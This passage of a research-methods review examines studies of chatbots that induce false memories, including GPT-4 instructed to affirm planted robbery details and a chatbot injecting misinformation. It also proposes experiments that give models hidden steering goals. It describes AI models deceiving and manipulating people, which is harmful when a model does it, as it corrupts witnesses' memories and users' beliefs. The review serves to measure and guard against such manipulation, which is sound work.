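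A filler task separates the video from the interview so that participants can't just hold the scene in mind. In the robbery study, participants played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes before the interview, then did a second filler task of the same length between the interview and the test. Real witnesses usually wait much longer. In *The history of an idea*, a review of half a century of this research, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) report that people accept misinformation more readily after a long delay, probably because a faded memory makes the discrepancy harder to notice. A laboratory interview minutes after the event may therefore underestimate the effect.

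The same review describes an experiment in which participants were exposed to false details about a burglary either once or three times, and the repeated details distorted their memories more. A model that improvises can easily repeat a false detail, so researchers need to count how often each one appears in each transcript.

### The robbery interviews

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned 50 to each of four groups. The control group took the memory test without an interview. The survey group answered the 25 questions on an online form. The third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved to the next question after each reply. The fourth group used a generative chatbot, which asked the same questions and used GPT-4 to comment on the answers.

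The researchers instructed GPT-4 to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answer was "in line with the evidence", and often to elaborate. When one participant agreed that there was a camera where the robbers dropped off the car, the chatbot replied that the camera had probably captured the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot answered that this did not match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a few people had noticed it. In the memory test, this participant reported seeing the tattoo.

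The table shows the share of the five false details that participants in each group reported immediately and a week later, when 194 of the 200 returned.

| Group | At once | After a week | Gap from control at once | Gap from control after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
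| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

These are percentages of details, averaged over people. The paper sometimes describes them as percentages of users, which is a different quantity. A group would score 40 per cent if everyone accepted two of the five details, or if 40 per cent of people accepted all five and the rest accepted none.

The abstract correctly reports that the generative chatbot induced over three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition, but only part of the increase comes from the chatbot. The two groups differ by 25.6 percentage points, or about 1.3 details out of five. Misleading questions on a plain form, with no chatbot, account for 10.8 points, more than two-fifths of the difference. Loftus demonstrated this effect in the 1970s. Moving the questions from a form to a scripted chatbot adds 5.2 points, a difference small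 enough to be chance. GPT-4's comments add the remaining 9.6.

Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group, at 1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. They subtracted 4 from the answer on the seven-point scale, so any false memory scores at least 1. The control group's average can be as low as 0.475 only if it includes zeros where people had no false memory. The score is therefore hard to interpret, because it rises with the number of false memories as well as with confidence in them.

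### What changed in a week

The generative chatbot's figure barely changed during the week, and Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be unusually stable. But the control group's figure almost doubled, from 10.8 to 20.4 per cent, although nobody had interviewed them. The gap between the groups so shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points, and the ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.8. The published standard errors imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 17 to 34 points for the first gap and 7 to 26 for the second.

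The first memory test probably caused part of the control group's rise. All participants answered whether they had seen a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo, and this was the first time any of these had been mentioned to the control group. Plain questions about absent objects had a similar effect in Loftus's 1975 experiment. Forgetting may also have contributed, since people who no longer remember how the robbers arrived have to guess.

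After a week, the generative chatbot's group still reported significantly more false details than the control group, but no longer significantly more than the survey group (p = 0.15) or the scripted chatbot's group (p = 0.10). This doesn't show that GPT-4's comments had stopped having an effect. The gap between the two chatbot groups had narrowed only from 9.6 to 8.4 points, and with fewer than 50 people in each group, a difference of that size can easily fall on either side of the significance threshold.

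A steady total is not good evidence of stable memories either, because someone may forget the car and start remembering the tattoo. To measure stability, researchers would have to track individual details and report how many of the people who first remembered the car still remembered it a week later. They could also keep the first test from affecting the second by testing half of each group only after the week. This would double the number of participants, but without it researchers cannot tell how large the gap would have been if they had not planted the details a second time.

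### What the robbery study measured

The researchers wrote the five misleading questions and told GPT-4 to back up anyone who accepted them. The experiment therefore measured how much a suggestive interview changes what people report (efficacy), not how often a model uses such tactics (propensity). GPT-4 might never have mentioned a car if it had been told to find out what happened.

Even the 9.6 points that GPT-4's comments added may have little to do with GPT-4 being a language model. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which human interviewers pressed witnesses to invent details and then confirmed those details, and the confirmation increased false memories. Loftus made a similar point about the robbery study in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* (2024): "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." The comments also repeated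 the false details, and repetition alone increases false memories. A fifth group, with a scripted chatbot that gave stock replies such as "That is in line with the evidence", would have helped separate the effect of feedback from the effect of GPT-4's fluency.

The comparison between the survey and the scripted chatbot has a similar problem. The researchers introduced both chatbots as AI police chatbots, while the survey was an ordinary online form. If the 5.2-point difference is real, the police label may explain it just as well as the chat format does.

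The study also lacked two comparison groups needed to measure covert steering. One is a neutral arm, in which GPT-4 interviews people without false details or slanted feedback. The other is a disclosed arm, in which people know the chatbot's aim. Those people might well have resisted it, as Dodd and Bradshaw's participants did when they knew the source of the false details.

The study establishes that a 10-to-20-minute interview with a chatbot instructed to mislead leads people to make more errors than the same questions on a form, at least immediately afterwards. This is reason enough for a police force thinking of buying such a system to inspect its instructions.

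### False claims in a discussion

In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), the same laboratory later tested a chatbot that makes the false claims itself. The researchers had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to five groups. One group did nothing further. Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, one honest and the other misleading. The last two discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other.

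*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), a PsyPost article, describes an experiment with GPT-4o. Each condition had 36 people, 12 for each of three articles, which covered elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. After the intervention, participants answered 15 questions about whether particular points, ten real and five misinformation, had appeared in the original article. They could answer yes, no or unsure, which is better than a scale that counts every leaning toward yes as a memory.

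People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories of any group and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their true memories than people in the honest conditions. An anonymous blog post about the study, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, reports that users of the misleading chatbot had 2.92 times as many false memories as people who only read the article, but the post is a weak source for this figure. The ratio also combines the effect of the false claims with the effect of conversation.

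To isolate conversation, the misleading chatbot has to be compared with the misleading summary, because people in both groups met false claims and only one group discussed them. The chatbot produced significantly more false memories. An even better measure takes the honest versions into account:

(misleading chatbot − honest chatbot) − (misleading summary − honest summary)

The first bracket measures how much false claims damage memory when people encounter them in a conversation, and the second measures the damage when people read them on a page. Subtracting the results for the honest versions removes the general effect of chatting or rereading on memory. This calculation is not possible for the robbery study because it had no honest chatbot.

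The comparison between a chatbot and a summary is less reliable if they don't present the same false claims equally often. A summary states each claim once, while a chatbot may repeat one several times and never mention another, depending on what the participant wants to talk about. If conversation misleads people through repetition, that is still an effect of conversation, but a summary that repeated its claims might mislead them just as much.

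According to the abstract, the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Both can be true, because a modest effect will often go undetected in a group of 36 people. The experiment tested memory only once, immediately, so it cannot show whether the chatbot's lead would have shrunk within a week, as it did in the robbery study.

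### Replications and later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the robbery study. Loftus and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025 and described the study as evidence that AI chatbots produce more false memories than conventional interviewing and that these memories persist. They did not mention the rise in the control group.

The human experiments behind this test are better supported. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated one of Loftus's 1978 traffic-sign experiments online. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto. In a second session, they read statements from supposed fellow witnesses that mentioned the right sign, the wrong sign or no sign. People who had read about the wrong sign were less likely than the controls to choose the right one.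 In a second experiment, participants had four answer options and bet points on their answers. The effect was still present but smaller, so some of the original effect probably came from people reporting what they thought the researchers wanted.

This set-up would work well for testing language models. Researchers can restage the accident with a different sign and keep everything else the same. A model could deliver the misleading information in place of the written statements.

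Other recent experiments have tested AI-made material without a conversation. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident. Two safeguards, actively looking for mistakes and watching footage from an officer's body camera, largely prevented this. MIT Media Lab describes a study in which people who saw AI-generated videos of altered images had about twice as many false recollections as people who saw the unaltered images again. Neither study measured what talking to a model adds, but the police-report experiment compared accurate and inaccurate versions of the same type of document, the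 kind of comparison that the robbery study lacked.

### The questions models choose for themselves

Child witnesses are especially suggestible, so psychologists have worked out in detail how to question them. The best questions are open, such as "Tell me what happened." Closed questions, such as "Did he wear a hat?", can introduce a detail the child has not mentioned. The worst are suggestive questions, such as "He hit you, didn't he?" Several recent studies let language models write the questions, and these studies are the best available evidence of how a model interviews when nobody has told it to mislead.

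In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 78 children aged six to eight watched a short video of a man and a child playing and taking photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 then interviewed 40 of the children, and 38 untrained university students each interviewed one of the others. An assistant typed the children's answers into ChatGPT and read its questions aloud. The model and the students received nearly identical instructions to ask open questions, with a warning that leading questions produce inaccurate answers.

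| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | about 11 | about 23 |
| Closed questions in total | 274 (63.0%) | 503 (57.7%) |
| Open questions in total | 1 (0.2%) | 27 (3.1%) |
| Correct details per interview, counting repeats | 14.90 | 23.00 |
| Different correct details per interview | 8.50 | 7.50 |
| False details per interview | 2.05 | 3.45 |

ChatGPT asked only one open question in 40 interviews, despite its instructions. Most of its acceptable questions were "what", "when" or "how" questions. The share of closed questions did not differ significantly between the model and the students. Children gave the model fewer false details, mainly because it asked fewer questions, and the number of false details per question was about the same. (The paper's table of averages has lower figures for false details, 1.73 for the model and 2.84 for the students, but the difference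 is in the same direction.) The model collected correct information more efficiently, with 0.90 new details per question against 0.46 for the students.

The study did not count suggestive questions separately, so it would have classed both "Did he wear a hat?" and "He hit you, didn't he?" as closed. Its results also suggest that judging an interview by its questions alone can mislead. Recommended questions drew more correct details than discouraged ones (1.58 against 0.97 per question), but also slightly more incorrect ones (0.18 against 0.12), presumably because children say more in reply to them. Roughly one detail in ten was wrong in both cases.

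A later model compared less well with a stronger group of human interviewers. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo in 16 interviews with child avatars, computer characters whose answers follow rules drawn from research on real children. The study compared the model with 32 psychologists and police officers, 21 of whom had received feedback on their questioning in earlier practice interviews. The model's instructions included "Do not ever ask leading questions." Nevertheless, about two-thirds of its questions were of a discouraged type (an average of 17.69 per interview, against 8.69 recommended questions), compared with about a quarter of the professionals' (6.81 against 18.75).

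Software classified the model's questions and people classified the professionals', which could have biased the comparison. Human coders checked a fifth of the software's classifications and agreed with 76.5 per cent of those they checked. Even if every disagreement had counted unfairly against the model, discouraged questions would still have made up a larger share of the model's questions than of the professionals'.

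The same paper reports a second task with the opposite result. GPT-4 and 60 psychologists each read 100 written excerpts from interviews and proposed the next question. Invitations to talk freely made up 67.8 per cent of GPT-4's questions and 5.4 per cent of the psychologists'. Questions that gave the child an option made up 3.7 per cent of GPT-4's questions and 31.4 per cent of the psychologists'. A model that can apply the rules to a single excerpt can evidently fail to follow them over a ten-minute conversation, so anyone testing for suggestive questioning should use whole interviews.

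Newer work is more favourable to the models. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, which HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026) announced in February, compared opening questions written by a model with ones written by people. These questions were meant to put a child at ease before standard questions about a mock event. Children talked more in response to the model's openings, gave more detailed answers, and later remembered the event more accurately.

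These results don't measure how often models mislead witnesses. "Discouraged" questions include repetitive and badly phrased ones, which may be harmless, and researchers in both studies of questioning told the model to avoid leading the child. The models are also several generations old. But the method would be easy to apply to the robbery video. Researchers could tell a current model only to find out what happened, let it interview witnesses in its own words, and have coders mark every detail that the model mentioned before the witness did. Checking those details against the video would give the number of false suggestions in each interview.

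The same procedure could test the effect of a hidden goal. One version of the model would be told to establish that the robbers came by car, and another would have no such goal. The transcripts would show how the goal changed the model's questions, and the memory test would show whether those changes affected what participants remembered. A third version might have no goal but a case file that wrongly mentions a car. This would probably be the most realistic of the three, since police are more likely to give a chatbot a mistaken file than an order to deceive.

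### When an interview helps memory

A chatbot's questions can also improve what witnesses remember. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested ChatCharlie, a chatbot modelled on the brief first interview that police in England and Wales conduct at or near the scene. It asks straightforward questions about what happened and stores the typed answers.

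The 90 participants were adults from the general population who acted as witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, a third of them gave a first account to ChatCharlie, a third gave one to a human interviewer, and a third gave none. A week later, a human interviewer questioned all of them at length. People who had used ChatCharlie correctly recalled an average of 56.67 out of 111 possible details, compared with 52.47 for those first interviewed by a human and 38.17 for those who gave no first account. The difference between the two kinds of first interview was not significant, but recall was clearly better after either one than after none.

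The extra details came with few additional mistakes. Errors averaged 6.57 with ChatCharlie and 5.97 with no first account, while overall accuracy was 89 per cent with ChatCharlie and 85 per cent without a first account. The results for confabulations, or entirely made-up details, are unclear. According to the paper's text, there were fewer after either kind of first interview, but the averages in its table are 0.87 with ChatCharlie, 1.63 with the human interviewer and 0.73 with neither.

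Dando and Adam attribute the benefit to practice, since recalling an event soon afterwards helps fix it in memory. This complicates the robbery study, whose control group had no such practice. An honest interview might have strengthened people's memory of the robbers walking up to the shop, leaving them with fewer false memories after a week than the control group had. If so, the 16.4-point gap understates the harm from the misleading interview. But an honest interview might also have helped very little, because it would have used yes-or-no questions, whereas ChatCharlie's witnesses had to describe the event in their own words. Researchers could find out by adding a group that gets the same chatbot and the same 25 questions, but with the five false details removed and neutral feedback.

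## Scoring how people yield and shift under a model's questioning

In the robbery interviews, GPT-4 mixed its questions with comments on the answers. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which Gisli Gudjonsson developed in the early 1980s, separates them. An examiner asks a set of misleading questions without comment, then criticises the answers and asks the whole set again.

### The procedure and the scores

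Participants believe they are taking a memory test. Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues (2024), in *Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited*, give the standard procedure:

1. The participant listens to a short story containing 40 details, each worth a point in recall.
2. The participant immediately repeats as much of the story as possible.
3. After about 50 minutes of other tasks, the participant recalls the story again.
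4. The examiner asks 20 questions about the story, 15 of them misleading.
5. Whatever the answers were, the examiner says firmly, "You have made a number of errors", and tells the participant to be more accurate.
6. The examiner asks the same 20 questions again.

The scale has two versions. GSS 1 tells the story of a woman who is robbed on holiday in Spain, and GSS 2 tells the story of a couple who save a neighbour's boy from a bicycle accident. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives two of the misleading questions from GSS 2. "Did the boy's bicycle get damaged when it fell to the ground?" invites the listener to agree to something the story never mentioned. "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?" offers a choice between two wrong answers.

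The table shows the scores, their maximums from *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues, 2024), and an invented participant's results.

| Score | What it counts | Maximum | Invented participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield 1 | Misleading questions accepted before the criticism | 15 | 4 |
| Yield 2 | Misleading questions accepted after the criticism | 15 | 6 |
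| Shift | Answers clearly changed after the criticism, on all 20 questions | 20 | 5 |
| Total | Yield 1 plus Shift | 35 | 9 |

Shift counts every answer that changes after the criticism, so it can differ from the difference between the two Yield scores. This participant might have accepted three more misleading questions, rejected one they had accepted earlier, and changed an answer to an ordinary question. Yield would then rise from 4 to 6, but Shift would be 5.

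Shift therefore counts changes away from the suggested answer as well as changes toward it. *Propriedades Psicométricas da Escala de Sugestionabilidade de Gudjonsson (GSS)* (Souza, 2024), a master's thesis that reviews the scale's reliability, describes how Gignac and Powell tried to score the two separately, using data from 220 Australian children. The separate scores did not work well statistically, but Gignac and Powell still advised against using Shift until researchers had validated it further. Anyone studying steering should at least report the direction of the changes. The invented participant moved toward the suggested answer three times and away from it once, so only three of the four changes could count as successes for a model trying to plant those details.

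The total of Yield and Shift is even harder to interpret. Someone who accepts nine misleading questions and then changes no answers scores 9, the same as the invented participant, but has responded quite differently. Polczyk and colleagues see little sense in adding the two scores outside clinical work, and point out that the total can be statistically significant when neither score is.

### Measuring the person or the questioner

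Researchers can give the standard version of the scale to all participants before an experiment to measure how suggestible each person is, then test whether high scorers are easier to steer. They can also use the scale's structure for the experiment itself, assigning people at random to different questioners and comparing the average scores.

Measuring how suggestible people are requires a different set-up from measuring how much a model influences them. If one model questions everyone and the average Yield 1 score is 6, the participants may have been suggestible or the model may have been good at misleading them. To measure suggestibility, researchers need to keep the questioner the same for everyone. To measure the model's influence, they need to vary the questioner and assign participants to questioners at random, so that differences between people even out across the groups.

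A study need not use every score from the scale to measure the trait. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* used a short version and analysed only Yield, because the researchers were worried about suggestive wording in their questionnaires, not about pressure from an interviewer. The same choice would suit a study of a model that asks leading questions but never disputes the answers. Leaving some days between the scale and the main experiment is also wise, since participants who have just been told that their memory is poor may be unusually ready to defer to a chatbot.

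### Putting a model in the examiner's place

In the adapted version, the model asks the 20 questions, and the false premises are in its wording. It makes no comment until it has asked all of them, because any earlier approval or doubt would affect Yield 1. It then pushes back, for example by telling the participant that several answers do not match the record, and asks everything again. Several arms are needed to work out what any change in the scores is due to:

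| Arm | First round | Before the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | The 20 questions on a web page | Standard criticism on the screen |
| Human examiner | A person types the same questions in a chat window | The same criticism |
| Scripted chatbot | A chatbot asks the same questions | The same criticism |
| Model with free pushback | A model asks the same questions | Criticism in the model's own words |
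| Neutral repeat | A chatbot asks the same questions | A request to answer again, without criticism |

Chan and colleagues compared a form, a scripted chatbot and a generative chatbot, but without a human examiner their study cannot show whether a model is more misleading than a person asking the same questions. The design here adds a human examiner who types, so that face and voice do not affect the comparison. A further arm with a face-to-face interview would show how the model compares with ordinary questioning.

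The neutral repeat is there because people change some answers whenever they hear a question twice. If they change two answers on average after a neutral request and five after the model's pushback, the pushback accounts for three of those changes. *Computer assessment of interrogative suggestibility* (Gorassini, Harris and colleagues, 2006) made this comparison with two automated versions of the scale, one with critical feedback and one with neutral feedback. The critical version produced more Shift.

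The first-round questions should be identical in every arm, even when the pushback differs. Letting the model improvise these questions too would be more realistic, but a difference in Shift between arms could then come from the questions rather than the pushback.

The questioner's tone can also affect scores. Baxter and Boon (2000), in *Interrogative suggestibility*, warn that differences in how examiners deliver the criticism can complicate scores. Bain and Baxter (2000), in *Interrogative Suggestibility*, compared an abrupt interviewer with a friendly one, and Souza reports that the abrupt style produced higher Shift and total scores. Researchers can keep a chatbot's tone constant more easily than a person's. They could also test polite and curt versions of the same model, since companies choose how their assistants speak.

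On Gudjonsson's scale, the interviewer criticizes the person's answers only after all 20 questions, but a chatbot is more likely to object straight away. The Bonn Test of Statement Suggestibility, for children aged 4 to 10, is closer to a chatbot conversation because it repeats eight of its questions immediately after the child answers. Rowsell and Colloff (2023), in *Critique of a measure of interrogative suggestibility for children*, describe a study in which 84 children took both tests. The children's Yield scores on the two tests correlated strongly (0.71), but their Shift scores correlated only weakly (0.33). Researchers who use immediate pushback therefore shouldn't treat their Shift scores as equivalent to Gudjonsson's.

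Scoring how people shift after a model's pushback may also be unfair to them, because changing an answer is sensible if the questioner probably knows better. People may reasonably assume, for example, that a police chatbot has access to the case file. The scale's criticism ignores what the person said, so someone who keeps a wrong answer scores as less suggestible than someone who corrects it. Researchers should tell participants in every arm the same thing about what the questioner knows, and count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

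A test of covert steering also needs an arm in which the model is given a hidden aim, such as getting people to say that the boy's bicycle was damaged, alongside the usual neutral and disclosed arms. Only answers about the targeted details would count toward the goal, and the aim should target several details because one question gives a very coarse score.

Participants should type their answers freely, as they would in a chat, and coders who do not know which arm each participant was in should score the answers. "I don't know" does not count as yielding. Scoring free answers can still be reliable. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, cite agreement between raters of 0.95 to 0.99 for the face-to-face scale.

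### Low scores on a screen

Hein and colleagues gave GSS 1 online to 560 German students, who accepted an average of only 1.44 of the 15 misleading questions before the criticism and 1.99 after it. They compared their results with those of earlier studies:

| Version and participants | Number | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British face-to-face norms, general population, GSS 1 | 157 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
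| German face-to-face, students, three studies, GSS 1 | 277 | 3.9–5.5 | 4.7–6.3 | 2.6–4.4 | 6.5–9.2 |
| German online, students, GSS 1 | 560 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| English online, students, GSS 1 | 41 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Japanese online, general population, GSS 2 | 442 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

So many of the German students scored near the bottom of the scale that it can hardly register lower scores or tell people apart, a problem called a floor effect. In the first round, one misleading question was accepted by nobody, and eight others by at most 6 per cent of students each. Another question, which 48 per cent accepted, accounted for a third of all the yielding. Accepting five questions put a student in the highest of the nine bands in the German online norms, although five is close to average in the British face-to-face norms.

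Moving the scale to a screen does not always have this effect. Wachi, Watanabe and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison between Japanese online and standard administrations of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, found only a small difference in Yield 1 between the online and face-to-face versions in Japan, and none in Yield 2, Shift or the total. The Japanese online scores differed from the British norms on everything except the total, so some differences in the table probably reflect language, culture or the choice of story.

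Hein and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low German scores. Students could read the story for as long as they liked, instead of hearing it once, and they chose their answers from a list that included "wrong", "I do not know" and "neither of them". The list seems the more likely cause. The online students recalled 19.7 details on average, fewer than the 24.4 in one German face-to-face study, so they don't seem to have known the story better, although people may also type less than they would say aloud. But students who see an option to reject the premise can easily infer that the premise may be false.

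Criticism on a screen can put people under pressure, but not reliably. The students who took Gorassini and colleagues' computer version changed 4.3 answers on average, more than the British norm of 2.9. The German students changed only 1.8 after much the same written criticism. Written suggestions can also have lasting effects. In *The immediate and delayed suggestibility examined by the online version*, Wachi, Watanabe and colleagues (2019) found that 20 per cent of 218 people remembered misleading details as part of the story two days later.

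### Internal consistency

Yield 1 also had low internal consistency in the German study. Internal consistency is the extent to which the questions in a test measure the same thing, so that people who accept one misleading question tend to accept others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of questions. If answers to different questions are uncorrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the variances for each question, and alpha is zero. The more positively correlated the answers are, the more the variance of the total exceeds that sum, and the closer alpha comes to 1. Rowsell and Colloff give 0.7 as the usual minimum for alpha.

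In the German data, the variances of the 15 questions sum to about 1.08, and the variance of Yield 1 is about 1.85. The formula for alpha gives 15/14 × (1 − 1.08/1.85), or roughly 0.44, which matches the reported 0.43 apart from rounding. Alpha was 0.65 for Yield 2 and 0.66 for Shift. Hein and colleagues call the reliability comparable to that of face-to-face versions, but this is hard to accept for Yield 1 because Gudjonsson's original study found 0.77.

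The German result is unusually poor. In Souza's meta-analysis, the average alpha was 0.75 for Yield and 0.67 for Shift, and the German study was the only one with an unacceptable value for Yield. The average for Yield was higher in studies using GSS 2 (0.79) than in those using GSS 1 (0.57), which include the German study. Gudjonsson and colleagues found an alpha of 0.82 for Yield 1 on GSS 2 among 454 Italian children aged 10 to 15. The children accepted an average of 7.54 misleading questions, which is far enough from the floor to leave room for individual differences.

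Low consistency does the most harm when researchers use the scale to measure a trait. With an alpha of 0.43, a true correlation of 0.5 between suggestibility and being steered would appear as about 0.33, even if the experiment measured steering perfectly. A researcher might wrongly conclude that suggestible people are hardly any easier to steer.

A low alpha matters less in an experiment that compares questioners, because random errors tend to cancel out in each arm's average. Low baseline scores are a greater problem. Suppose people accept 50 per cent more misleading questions from a model than from a form. From the British average of 4.6, that is an increase of 2.3 questions, and the experiment would need about 27 people in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. From the German online average of 1.44, the increase is only 0.72, and each arm would need about 56 people. Both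 sample sizes assume that the spread of scores stays as it was in the original sample. Protective measures are harder still to test, since at the German average even a perfect warning could prevent only 1.44 acceptances per person.

Researchers can avoid much of this by playing the story once as a recording, removing the answer buttons, and piloting the questions on the form. If 20% to 60% of people accept a question's suggestion, there is room for a model to raise the rate and for a disclosure to lower it. The scores would no longer be comparable with published norms, but an experiment with its own comparison arms doesn't need them.

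The 50-minute delay may also be impractical online, where people often leave partway through. *Shortened versions of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale meet the standards* (Smeets, Leppink and colleagues, 2009) compared the standard procedure with three versions that left out the delay, some or all of the recall tests, or both, and found no significant differences. However, each group had only 20 people. If scores vary as much as in the British norms, groups of that size can reliably detect only Yield 1 differences of nearly three questions or more. Smeets and colleagues expected larger samples to give similar results, but a pilot study would be a safer basis for dropping the delay.

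### Milder questions

Many of the scale's questions are more aggressive than a careful interviewer would ask. Most legal systems restrict suggestive questioning of witnesses, so a high score may show how someone responds to questions they would seldom meet. Polczyk and colleagues tested a milder set that Baxter and others had written in 2006, in which gentler questions replaced the most aggressive ones, especially those offering two false alternatives. The story and the criticism stayed the same. Both scores were significantly lower with the milder questions in all three experiments:

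| Experiment | Yield 1, mild | Yield 1, standard | Shift, mild | Shift, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (195 people) | 3.16 | 4.11 | 4.04 | 5.08 |
| 2 (198 people) | 3.80 | 5.69 | 4.00 | 5.42 |
| 3 (180 people) | 3.82 | 6.47 | 3.95 | 4.78 |

The fall in Shift is surprising because participants heard the same criticism in both versions. Polczyk and colleagues suggest that the harsher questions left people less certain of their answers and therefore easier to push. If so, a model's pushback will work better after a run of difficult or confusing questions, and a Shift score depends on the whole interview, not just the criticism.

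A test of a chatbot should use questions roughly as suggestive as those the chatbot would ask in real use. For most products, the milder set is probably closer to those questions, and the standard set would exaggerate the risk. But the milder set produces scores nearer the minimum, and its Yield scores were less internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.66 against 0.78 for the standard set.

Milder questions can also hide the benefit of a safeguard. In the first experiment, Polczyk and colleagues warned half the participants that some questions might be misleading. The warning cut average Yield from 5.09 to 3.18 with the standard questions, but only from 3.30 to 3.02 with the milder ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The milder questions left little yielding to prevent, so someone who tested only those might wrongly conclude that warnings are useless. Including both sets, as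 Polczyk and colleagues did, avoids choosing between realism and sensitivity.

### Memory, courts and questions without a known answer

Critics have long objected that the scale partly measures memory. People who have forgotten the story have more reason to trust the question. Polczyk and colleagues name poor memory and lower intelligence as the traits most consistently linked to high scores. *FASD and Intellectual Disability Equivalence* (Gilbert, Azumara and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies and found that people with intellectual disabilities scored 1.11 standard deviations higher on Yield 1 than comparison groups, a large difference. But a story about strangers may be especially hard for them to remember, and they are less suggestible about events that matter to them.

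Gudjonsson's defenders can reply that uncertainty is part of what makes a real witness suggestible, so removing it would make the test less realistic. Researchers can also use the free recall before the questions to adjust for memory. In an experiment on a model, random assignment gives the groups similar memories on average. The size of the effect still depends on how well people remember the story, so a result from a forgettable story may not apply to a vivid event.

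Souza recounts that Gudjonsson developed the scale after English courts asked him to assess how reliable a person's testimony was. American courts have disagreed about it. In 2001 the Massachusetts Appeals Court found no evidence in the case before it that the scale was scientifically valid or reliable, but in 2003 the Oregon Court of Appeals held that an expert's testimony about a defendant's score was admissible. Judging one defendant requires a more dependable score than comparing averages does, because measurement errors in one person's score do not cancel out. Even a dependable score describes only the witness, so if a chatbot had done the questioning, the court would learn more about the interview from the transcript and from an experiment with the same chatbot.

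Suggestibility under questioning is also a poor predictor of other kinds of suggestibility. *Revisiting The Domain Of Suggestion* (2025), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found almost no correlation between interrogative scales and scales of response to direct suggestions, such as being told that one's arm is growing heavy. A high Yield score therefore doesn't imply that someone is easily influenced in general.

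The scale's main limit for measuring covert steering is that it works only when researchers know the right answer. For example, they could give shoppers a fact sheet on two water filters that says filter B's cartridge needs replacing every six months, then have a chatbot ask how they would cope with replacing it every month. Yield would count the false facts that shoppers accepted. It would not measure the influence of the retailer's assistant in the original example, which changed what the shopper bought without saying anything false.

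## Telling changed belief from compliance

If the shopper tells the chatbot that she could cope with replacing filter B's cartridge every month, she may now believe that it needs replacing that often. She may remember the six-month figure from the fact sheet but not want to contradict the chatbot. Or she may have forgotten that figure and assumed the chatbot was right. Her Yield score is the same in each case. A single rating of support for a congestion charge, taken straight after a conversation, is just as ambiguous.

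Psychologists call it compliance when a person goes along with a suggestion without believing it, and internalisation when the person comes to believe or remember it. Compliance can do immediate harm, for example when a witness signs a false statement. But a model that obtains only compliance has not steered people's beliefs.

The same wrong answer can have several causes. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) discuss a witness called Mike, who reports a screwdriver when the tool was a hammer. Mike may have missed the hammer and remember only hearing about a screwdriver. He may remember both tools and trust the later information more, or remember neither and guess. Or the suggestion may have damaged his memory of the hammer. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, add that people may play along with what the experimenter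 seems to want.

Playing along is a demand effect, a change in people's answers caused by their idea of what the researchers hope to find. A neutral arm does not remove demand effects from a study of steering. Only the model that argues for the congestion charge shows people which answer somebody wants, so the difference between the arms includes any effect of wanting to oblige.

### Evidence from the suggestibility scale

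The most direct way to find out why people accepted a suggestion is to ask them where they encountered it. In *Interrogative suggestibility: Was it just compliance or a genuine false memory?*, Mastroberardino and Marucci (2013) gave people the GSS 2 and then a source test. For each question, participants said whether the relevant information had been in the story or only in the questions, or that they did not know. The researchers counted an accepted false detail as internalised if the participant placed it in the story, and as compliance if the participant placed it in the questions.

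Overall, more answers were compliant than internalised. Yield 1 reflected both internalisation and compliance, while Shift, the changing of answers after criticism, seemed to be mostly compliance. In a second experiment, the half of participants who took the source test a day later had internalised less than those who took it immediately.

Polczyk and colleagues used a similar source test in their experiments with milder questions. The table shows the results from the first experiment, averaged over the mild and standard questions and over participants who did and did not receive a warning.

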